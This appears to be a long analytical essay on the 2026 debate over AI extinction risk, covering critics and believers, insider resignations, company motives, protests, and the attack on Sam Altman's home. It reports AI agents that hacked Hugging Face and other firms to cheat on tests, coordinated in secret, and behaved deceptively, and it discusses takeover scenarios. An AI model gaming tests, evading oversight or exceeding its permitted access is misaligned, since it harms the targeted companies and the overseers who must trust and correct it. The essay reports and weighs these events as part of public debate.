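The standard answer is that an AI could seek power as a means to some other goal, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch the machine off. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while trying to do well on a test. According to Enikos, Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate, said the model knew it should not attack Hugging Face. Pinker's objection could still hold, since stealing test answers is far less extreme than killing people.

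In his second reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), Pinker quoted the grimmer ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In that ending, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Pinker noted that the authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, and that it was only six weeks away. This is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes puts the killing in mid-2030, so 2027 cannot have been their date for extinction. He also acknowledges that their median forecasts were later still.

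Pinker is more convincing when he mocks the probabilities. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five on one occasion and one in three on another. Pinker calls such figures "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins (2026) praises in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*. No formula produces these numbers, and people should not treat the difference between them as a measurement, but they do show that Alexander considers the danger large.

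Pinker and Alexander are closer on policy than their tone suggests. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and concedes that he did not expect companies to release products so recklessly. He wants careful safety engineering, backed by independent oversight, legal accountability and human control, and thinks doom-mongering does nothing to help. Alexander wants more safety research and an international agreement to slow down. But if careful engineering takes longer than competition between companies allows, what Pinker wants would also require slower development.

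### The mood in September 2026

By the time Pinker wrote his first letter, several journalists had come to the opposite view. Days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, the journalist Stephen Witt published an essay in The New York Times describing a "vibe shift" among AI researchers. He found that more of them feared AI was becoming too powerful to understand or control. Common Dreams reports that the summer's incidents had convinced Witt of the need for a global pause on AI research and development.

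He cited two incidents involving OpenAI's agents. In one, more than a thousand agents that were supposed to work in isolation found each other through secret message boards, and about 700 took part directly in the attack on Hugging Face. Earlier, in May, another group had got into an abandoned German-language programming wiki and looked there for ways to see test questions in advance. Sydney Von Arx, who studied the May incident, suspects there are other cases.

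The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* compares hacks by AI agents to cockroaches, since anyone who sees one probably has many. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had hacked four other companies, and Meta disclosed that its agents had hacked one. The article also quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Cotra had read the evidence closely, but this is an impression, and nobody knows how to measure the remaining distance. The article notes that the agents showed no superhuman intelligence, though they were well coordinated and very persistent.

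Public attention to the extinction argument seems to have changed more than researchers' views. In his newsletter, Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith cites a survey of thousands of AI researchers, published in 2024, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or something similarly bad was 5% to 10%. The average was between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Several people had left AI companies with warnings before Coxon did. Smith isn't sure why Coxon's resignation got so much more attention, but suggests that the Hugging Face attack and AI's success in mathematics had already made people nervous.

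Moods can also reverse, and Freethink's *The AI vibe shift* had earlier described a move the other way, from doom to realism. Researchers' feelings are therefore weaker evidence than their systems' behaviour, and some sceptics dispute what the systems did. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) argues that calling software "rogue" unhelpfully treats it as human, making good headlines but hiding the real issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, which nobody has shown, but a company that cannot keep its software inside a test still has a serious problem.

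Other sceptics accept the facts but reject the conclusion. Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford, thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence. But he told Mounk, in *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, that extinction by AI is a made-up risk familiar from films, about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. The comparison is weak because several of the world's richest companies are trying to build powerful AI.

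Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, worried about AI doom as early as 2016, when he was reading Bostrom at Oxford, but has since become less worried. He now believes that the focus on extinction will itself "get people killed", and he expects security failures to give humanity plenty of chances to learn and, if necessary, to stop. Writers have thus changed their minds in both directions, though some, like Pinker, have done so only partly.

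### Can anyone prove the claim wrong?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu run Mechanize, a company whose critics tell them its work will destroy the world. They complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that the extinction argument has no standard version to answer, and they do not think anyone can test it.

They are right that the final prediction is nearly impossible to test. If it comes true, nobody will be left to record the result, and if it doesn't, survival proves little. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%, and an observer begins by trusting them equally. If humanity survives the decade, the observer's confidence in the pessimist should fall only to

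0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.99) ≈ 45%.

Ten years without a catastrophe would do little to show which side is right. Some believers' predictions are also too vague to be proved wrong. In *The Problem*, an introduction to the argument written for MIRI, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) did not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but said they would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

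The steps leading to the conclusion are easier to test than the conclusion itself. If extinction is a real danger, models should keep becoming more capable, they should sometimes pursue goals in ways their developers forbade, and training should not easily stop them from doing so. Models could instead have stopped improving, or become steadily more obedient as they grew more intelligent. So far the first prediction has held up very well. The summer's incidents give some support to the other two, though a few months of trouble can't show that the problem is permanent.

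Sceptics have also made testable predictions, and many have failed. In 2023, DAIR treated AI with "human-competitive intelligence" as imaginary. In October 2025, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that large language models were overrated and heading for a dead end, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Within a year, such models were solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations, so the expectation that AI would stay weak is no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk of extinction.

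### Earlier alarms

Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* summarises, in Romanian, a New York Times essay that presents Coxon as the latest in a long line of prophets. Americans have lately heard apocalyptic warnings about the climate, Covid, falling birth rates, smartphones and the collapse of democracy. The essay suggests that each prophet extrapolates a rising trend and calls it humanity's destiny, ignoring the complicated ways people respond. Korman similarly says that history is full of stories about how things could have gone badly but never did.

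Past false alarms are a good reason to demand evidence before believing the next one, but they don't prove that this one is false. Nobody would be left to look back on a correct prediction of human extinction, so every past prediction that people can examine was bound to be wrong. Alarms about smaller disasters are a fairer test, and their record is mixed. People who warned in February 2020 that Covid would upend ordinary life were right, and Greg Jensen of the hedge fund Bridgewater compares the present state of AI to that month.

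People also sometimes escape a disaster because they heeded the warning, so the essay's point about human responses supports campaigners as much as their critics. If humanity usually avoids disaster because somebody raises the alarm and others act, its survival doesn't show that the alarm was unnecessary.

AI has its own history of failed forecasts, many of which promised too much. In the 1950s, some of the field's founders expected machines to match human thought within a couple of decades. Prospect notes that a computer did not beat the world chess champion until 1997. This record was a reasonable basis for doubt while progress was slow, but it is a much weaker one now that forecasts of slow progress are the ones failing.

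### Would a cleverer machine win?

This leaves the question of whether intelligence would give a machine enough power to defeat everyone. Bensinger and colleagues argue that human ability is not a natural limit, because once people automate a mental task, computers usually go on to do it far better and faster than any human. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

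Go is a convenient example, however, because the rules never change, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times. A machine trying to seize control of a country could not rehearse, and its opponents could disconnect equipment.

Korman relies on this difference. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, he says humanity would easily defeat a country of Einsteins in a data centre. His host, Liron Shapira, raises the number to a billion minds thinking ten times as fast as people. In one year they would do ten billion years' worth of thinking, more than everyone alive could do in the same time. Korman still bets on humanity. He says bad things could happen short of extinction, and people would then step in, if necessary by having Donald Trump order a drone strike on the data centre. Shapira answers that he can't see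 who is holding the stop button.

Korman's position could hold even if AI becomes powerful, so the past year's progress does not refute it. But it assumes that the first serious failure will be survivable, that somebody will notice it, and that somebody with enough authority will act. The Hugging Face attack was survivable. OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch, Singal writes, and development went on afterwards. Cotra expects future swarms to be better at hiding their activity, and doubts that people will get such a clear warning again before it is too late.

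## Do commentators trust warnings from AI companies?

Outsiders can't easily check how close AI has come to a takeover. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that AI companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them, and see early data on later models months ahead. The people best placed to warn the public also profit from AI, so many commentators wonder about their motives.

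Amodei's September essay calling for a slowdown drew open distrust from some commentators. Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed his call within days. The Financial Times thought the world should listen when such fierce competitors agreed on slowing down, but National Review remained suspicious of "early movers who call for government regulation" (The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*). Business Standard's *Pacing the AI frontier* (2026) welcomed the discussion but suspected "performative virtue signalling". The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) considered the companies' possible motives and called the suspicions natural, but still supported a slowdown.

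### Fear as advertising

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said days before the essay that AI companies were stressing security because they planned to sell security products. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked, according to The Indian Express. Fortune (2026) made a milder version of the charge in January, when Amodei published an earlier essay on AI's dangers. It said he often credited the "constitution" that Anthropic writes for its model Claude with reducing those dangers, and described this as partly a way to set the brand apart from its rivals.

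Claiming that nobody can control AI is much worse advertising than claiming that it will soon be able to hack anything, which makes the product sound powerful. Yet Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Days before the alarm, OpenAI was promoting GPT-6 Astra partly as a way to book tennis courts and order takeaways, according to an article carried by the Argentine site Formosa Deportiva. This suggests that its marketing staff did not think fear sold subscriptions.

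Investors and governments may react differently from customers, because they might pay more for a technology they think will decide the future. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of about $2 trillion when Amodei wrote, and filed to do so six weeks later. But talk of extinction also encourages laws that could make those shares worth less. If the warnings were meant as marketing, they were working badly, since Axios found that the companies were panicking about public hostility and feared that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the elections.

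OpenAI, which had been aiming for a valuation of $1 trillion, suggested it might postpone its stock market listing because of safety concerns. MyJoyOnline's *Questions mount over what an AI 'slowdown' would look like* leaves open whether the company was acting responsibly or had less noble reasons.

### Rules that keep rivals out

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few dominant Silicon Valley firms wanted to write the rules for everyone else, and called them "a cartel by any other name". He was reacting in particular to Amodei's request for relief from antitrust law, which normally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit production.

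Such relief would be valuable to the leading companies even if AI were perfectly safe. Each spends enormous sums to avoid falling behind, so an agreement to go more slowly would save them all money without any of them losing its place. Safety rules can also favour large companies by accident. If compliance cost $20 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and half of revenue for one earning $40 million.

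How much this matters depends on the details of each proposal. The law that Amodei outlined in November would apply to companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic and spare most start-ups. An antitrust exemption could cover only work on safety standards, with officials present. Altman thought companies could begin work on common standards without waiting for an exemption. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, backed independent auditors but said a handful of entities must not control the frontier.

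On 28 July, the day more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked for a way to slow AI, Mark Zuckerberg told The New York Times that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". He said that controlling AI tightly would mean "abandoning our values". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that Meta's own chief scientist signed the employees' letter that day. The Next Web describes the accusation that big laboratories want to shut out competitors as "a charge, not a proven motive", which seems fair.

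The accusers have interests too. Huang sells most of the chips used for AI, and a slowdown would make the need for them less urgent. Gomez competes with the companies he criticises, and Meta had just joined Nvidia and Microsoft in a campaign for models that anyone can download. If Amodei's interest is a reason to reject his warning, Huang's is an equally good reason to be wary of his reassurance.

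### Promises in place of law

Gabriela Ramos, a former assistant director-general of UNESCO, suspects that Amodei's plan might pre-empt regulation just as pressure to regulate was building in Congress and the states. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, she asks who would choose the "embedded evaluators" he wants inside companies. She also objects to Hassabis's proposed standards body because she thinks the industry would have too much influence over its funding and operation. She still welcomes the appeal, but wants governments to call the slowdown themselves, which would remove the suspicion. She also wants them to use the time to hire experts who can inspect the models.

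Something close to the outcome Ramos feared has happened. After Amodei's essay, the White House summoned the heads of the biggest AI companies, and six firms, including Anthropic and OpenAI, promised to "self-police" (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). But Trump had never wanted binding rules and might have refused them whatever the companies asked for.

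The companies' requests also vary with the audience. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. A couple of weeks earlier, Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had attended a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina, where American officials urged other countries to leave AI largely unregulated. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes a Reuters assessment that this aim largely matched the thinking of the biggest AI companies. Their attendance doesn't show that the four executives endorsed the aim, and Amodei was not among them. Still, critics can fault a company that asks for strict laws at home and loose ones abroad.

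### "They could just stop"

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, told Amodei to stop pretending that his motives were purely altruistic. Sacks said that if the companies did not want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, and that asking for their favourite regulations first would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". JD Vance, the vice-president, said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, had said much the same about the July letter.

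The usual reason given for building AI despite warning about it is that anyone who stops alone lets someone less careful take the lead. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy. People can be wrong to keep racing and still fully believe their own warnings, so continued building is poor evidence of insincerity.

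Another problem with Sacks's version is that he wants the companies to agree among themselves, which antitrust law might prevent. When Amodei asks for permission to make such an agreement, Gomez calls it a cartel. The two criticisms can't both be right about the same request, unless each company is supposed to slow down separately, hoping the others do the same.

The charge is stronger against someone who calls for restraint and then speeds up AI development without being pressured to. Musk, for example, signed the 2023 pause letter and now runs one of the companies competing to develop AI.

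### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician who trained at Cambridge, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and announced it in posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, where his job was to make models more capable. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

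He said that AI's own builders sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to him, executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company had no business starting (International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

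Jacob Coxon qualified his warnings more in interviews than in his posts. He told CNN that current models posed no risk of extinction because they could not outsmart people to that degree. He feared a system that improved itself faster than anyone could supervise. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he expected pressure to make companies cut corners later, and he warned that fear of OpenAI or China could become an excuse for going faster (Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He wanted companies to coordinate, and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

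Coxon left Anthropic after four months. Employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he had no stock in the company whose value he might try to raise.

Several people who stayed at Anthropic supported Coxon. Hubinger wrote that he was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Benton's colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior employees are generally more worried.

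### How the story spread

Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The Week later put the views at over 172 million. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", reached about a million in two days.

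Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, explains the attention Coxon received by looking at his audience rather than his argument. More senior people had already said similar things, but by September most Americans opposed data centres near their homes and were ready to hear bad news about AI. Lichtenberg also cites the economists' idea of an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he is right.

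Much of the coverage took him seriously. Time ran a cover story on the industry's growing alarm, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026). Axios pointed out that a "low-level" employee of four months had taken over the national conversation with a warning Amodei and others had been giving for years. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) noted that people had often dismissed such predictions as marketing or as a bid for helpful regulation, but also reported a wave of support from employees at other companies. TechCentral.ie was more sceptical, asking why firms so frightened of AI also wanted a huge expansion of data centres.

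Some details were lost or misreported as the warnings spread. The line about extinction was repeated much more widely than Coxon's remark that today's models could not cause it. In The Tribune, Ramos attributed the estimate of more than 10% to an engineer who had resigned, but it came from Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic.

### David Robinson and the people who stayed

David Robinson left OpenAI about three weeks after Coxon left Anthropic. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had helped to draft its framework for judging whether a model is too risky to release, and had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company's culture was broken and that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI releases systems, finds problems and then strengthens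 its safeguards. Robinson argued that this guarantees regular failures, which get worse as models improve.

He wanted companies to learn from nuclear plants and airports, where one broken part or mistake should not cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to show that models behave safely when nobody is watching, before anyone builds much stronger ones. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

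Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone (Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). This gives sceptics only weak grounds for suspicion, because people also hire publicists for true stories, and an essay attacking a former employer would be an unusual way to promote its products.

Both resignations help show that fear inside the companies is real. They are also evidence against the companies, since both men left because they thought their employers' conduct did not match the danger. The July letter signed by employees is weaker evidence of fear than the resignations. Many signers presumably own stock that a slowdown could make less valuable, so signing went against their financial interest. But most of them probably risked little, because they could sign without resigning, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter,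 and the signers requested only the ability to slow down later.

### What a motive can show

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that a company would issue a warning 90% of the time if the danger were serious, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings are good for business. All three figures are invented. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance at

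(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%.

If the company would warn just as readily whether or not the danger is real, the figure stays at 10%. A selfish motive can make a warning worthless as evidence without making the danger any less likely than it was before the warning. Critics who expose the motive therefore can't conclude from it that AI is safe. They still have to address the evidence that doesn't depend on trusting Amodei, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which its victim could confirm.

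Insiders can sincerely believe their warnings and still be mistaken. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he believes what he says, and his colleagues' remarks suggest that many of them do too. But Axios describes employees who watch AI improve all day and then spend their evenings discussing it with equally absorbed people, and a company known for worrying about AI will attract people who worry about it. Marks's observation that senior staff are more afraid could mean that they know more, or that they have spent longer among such colleagues. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, puts the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, but even an honest insider is partly guessing at such a number.

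### Telling commitment from publicity

A company that believes its own warnings should sometimes act on them even when it loses money by doing so. OpenAI has done this at least twice. It paused training on GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks, and on 28 September it cancelled the release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly on alignment tests and been more deceptive. A firm interested only in publicity would have had little reason to give up a finished product. The loss was limited, though, because OpenAI released a different model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the next day.

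Pledges that companies keep after public attention fades are better evidence than new ones. In 2023 OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged it 20% of the company's compute, then dissolved it within a year. OpenAI also disbanded its team preparing for human-level AI in October 2024, and Superalignment's successor lasted 16 months, according to The Next Web. These reorganisations don't prove that the work stopped, but anyone assessing the pledges of September 2026 should check in 2028 how much compute and how many staff safety research actually received.

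Outsiders also need to see what the company would rather hide. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although the institute has since tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Embedded evaluators would be more convincing if someone else chose them and they could publish bad news without the company's permission.

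Stuart Russell sets the most demanding standard. He called Amodei's plan "completely backwards" because Amodei would slow progress and hope that this left enough time for safety, whereas Russell would allow progress only once developers had met safety requirements set beforehand. He compared the plan to a drug company promising a new cancer medicine every year and hoping to finish the trials in time. A company could adopt Russell's rule by publishing in advance which test results would make it stop, and letting an outsider decide whether they had occurred. If they had, the company would have to stop even if a rival was about to overtake it.

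## Do protest and strong language help or harm the cause?

Few campaigners expect an AI company to adopt a rule like Russell's without outside pressure, but they disagree about what kind of pressure works. Most of them lobby or march. Lobbying has produced the clearest results so far, namely the signatures ControlAI has collected from British parliamentarians. The marches have attracted reporters but haven't persuaded any company to stop. A few activists have gone further and gone on hunger strike or broken the law. Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that governments should be ready to bomb data centres.

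### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. The San Francisco Standard (2025) quotes his demand that the company's managers and employees "immediately stop their reckless actions" and work to repair the harm they had done. Days later Michaël Trazzi began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. In his statement, *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked everyone at the company to do all they could to stop the race to more powerful AI. Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam to join him on the third day. Trazzi told Dazed that climbing stairs now tired him but the support gave him energy.

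A hunger strike is good evidence that the striker is sincere, and employees have to walk past it. But an employee who agrees with the striker can still argue that rivals would carry on if one company stopped. Reichstadter's strike lasted 30 days, according to KALW (2025), and neither company stopped building stronger models. Demis Hassabis later spoke favourably of a joint pause, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced him. The most lasting result may be that Trazzi went on to organise the Stop the AI Race marches.

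### Stop AI in court

Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner founded Stop AI in 2024 to campaign for a permanent global ban on superintelligence. Both had belonged to PauseAI. Holly Elmore told Goldman that she threw them out because they wanted to break the law in protest.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. They refused a police offer to let them continue on the public pavement a few feet away, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*. One of them, Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old former college teacher, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that she was willing to go to jail if it helped spread the warning about AI.

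The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanours in June 2026. The judge dismissed one of them, interfering with a business, on free-speech grounds. He sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she expected to serve seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*).

The trial let Stuart Russell explain the dangers of AI to a jury as an expert witness. The jurors still convicted Kaufmyn, which disappointed her, but they had to decide whether she had trespassed, so their verdict doesn't show what they thought of his warning. About 20 supporters came to hear her announce the sentence. Gazetteer SF says Stop AI has struggled to win support in the city even as anger about data centres has grown. Kaufmyn and her colleagues are now turning to the city's legislators, since "they're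 the ones that need to stop those companies". Groups that never broke the law had already reached the same conclusion.

In November 2025 Kirchner, one of Stop AI's two founders, allegedly assaulted another leader of the group during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers warned police that he had threatened to murder people at its offices. According to its statement in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, Stop AI had found his home unlocked and empty, and it alerted the big AI companies' security teams itself. The group says it removed both founders in 2025. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026.

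### Yudkowsky's article in Time

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in Time that he had not signed the pause letter because he thought six months was far too little. He called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Countries would track every AI chip sold and lower the limit on training compute as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster anyway, he wrote, members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

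Opponents soon called Yudkowsky's mention of airstrikes a demand for violence. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* complained that he wanted readers to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his plan might cause. In an April 2026 debate, Shapira recalled that the investor Marc Andreessen had treated the word "airstrike" as proof that people worried about AI had become a violent movement. Shapira's guest, the blogger and short seller Steven Balik, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" for mentioning airstrikes, though he also thought most of what Yudkowsky said was empty talk.

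Yudkowsky replied within two days that all law rests on force. People who defy a law may go to jail, and enforcing a treaty may take sanctions or even a war. He thought writers should admit this so that readers could decide whether the policy justified the force. But he distinguished lawful force from private violence. He dislikes restrictive planning laws, for example, but thinks it would harm society if somebody shot a city councillor for enforcing them. He also denied proposing a nuclear first strike. He meant the risk that a country might retaliate with nuclear weapons after its data centre was bombed.

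He is right that the article does not encourage a lone attacker, so "incitement" is the wrong word. It proposes that governments agree on a rule, announce it and enforce it together, none of which a private person can do.

A better objection is that the plan goes well beyond enforcing a treaty. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* pointed out that Yudkowsky's plan calls for attacking countries whether or not they have signed. Most treaties bind only their members. Yudkowsky accepted that his proposal was extraordinary, and cited Israel's 1981 air strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. MIRI's 2025 draft treaty keeps the threat of attack, but sanctions would normally come first.

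His frankness also had a drawback, because "airstrike" is easier to remember than the conditions he attached to it, and opponents were still quoting the word three years later.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

The dispute revived after someone firebombed Sam Altman's home in San Francisco on 10 April 2026. The fire damaged a gate, and nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters, which prosecutors say he had threatened to burn down. They say he was carrying a document that warned of humanity's "impending extinction", discussed killing Altman and listed other AI executives.

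The man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, which carry 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges. His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis and prosecutors have overcharged him. Courthouse News reports that prosecutors complained that a doctor's report they received was mostly blacked out.

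In June police were looking for a young woman who had called the accused man's hotel on his behalf and might have been an accomplice (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of prosecution), but his lawyer was not seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

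Moreno-Gama had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, including one in December 2025 saying it was "time to actually act". PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none of his messages explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one that was ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. PauseAI condemned the attack without reservation and banned him. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

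### Is extinction talk to blame?

Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of the movement, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said some criticism of AI was "not necessarily responsible" and had consequences. His colleague Jason Wolfe publicly objected to treating all critics as dangerous, then softened his complaint after reading Lehane's full remarks (Duffy, *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*).

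Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame the violence on the mere existence of such groups. He warns that ignoring people's fears about a technology can cause resentment and, among a few people, extremism.

If prosecutors have described the document accurately, the idea of extinction influenced the choice of target. That doesn't show the idea was enough to cause the attack, since a great many people have heard the same warning and harmed nobody. But a warning that is very unlikely to move any one listener to violence can still contribute to attacks if enough people hear it. If it helped push one listener in 50 million into an attack (an invented figure), a warning that reached 150 million people would contribute to three attacks.

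That is a reason to give the warning carefully, but it doesn't show that the warning is false. It would also be odd to blame only campaigners, since Altman himself signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and wrote after the attack that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026) reports. Campaigners can also explain why violence wouldn't achieve its aim. Killing one executive would leave his company, its models and its rivals in place, and would make a treaty harder to win.

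PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone, with nobody to urge restraint. This is plausible, but the case does not fit it well, because the suspect had found two organisations that told him violence was unacceptable and, if the charges are true, he used violence anyway.

### A wider movement

Many people outside the movement reacted to the attack with jokes and praise, while people who work on AI safety promptly condemned it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* takes this contrast as a sign of how far apart the two groups are. It describes the crowd at the March protest in San Francisco as mostly male and nearly all white, with signs that few passers-by would understand. The essay suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of warning people before building a movement that could turn their fear into political action.

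Transformer traces the problem to the AI safety field's habit of talking mainly to researchers, executives and officials. For years, people in the field deliberately kept the public out because they feared that publicity would start a race to superintelligence. They had some reason to fear this, since Bostrom's 2014 bestseller about the dangers of superintelligence partly inspired the founding of OpenAI. But the race is now well under way, so avoiding publicity can no longer prevent it. Meanwhile, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors has reported raising more than $75 million. In a survey about the field's mistakes, 17 prominent AI safety experts complained mainly that its arguments were too theoretical and its culture too insular.

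The essay recommends starting from what already worries people, such as jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance, and letting the conversation move from there to extinction. Sanders does something similar by campaigning against data centres as well as superintelligence, and one poll found that most voters supported his bill.

Safety advocates have long feared that everyday concerns about AI would crowd extinction risk out of legislation. The Zurich experiments suggest that readers can worry about both, but a bill can address only so many issues. Voters who joined because they feared for their jobs might be content with a tax and a retraining scheme, even if companies kept building superintelligence. A movement that relies on left-wing economic anger may also lose the Republicans whose votes it needs. Elmore told Goldman that PauseAI vets volunteers and controls its message closely to avoid association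 with extreme views, which would be harder in a much larger movement.

### Shaming people who join AI companies

Campaigners also disagree about how to treat researchers who take safety jobs at AI companies. Elmore shames them in public, whereas PauseAI wants its members to argue in good faith. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* presents respect as part of the strategy as well as good manners.

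Shame could work if it made these jobs embarrassing enough that good recruits turned the companies down. But it probably hurts employees who already sympathise with the movement most, because they value campaigners' opinions. Campaigners depend on those employees for warnings like those from Jacob Coxon, David Robinson and the signatories of the July letter, which people took seriously because they came from insiders. Public shaming might lead to a few more resignations like Coxon's, or it might make worried employees avoid campaigners. Singling out individuals also carries a risk of violence that criticising a company's policy does not, since the suspect in one attack allegedly carried a list of names.

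### Radical wings in other movements

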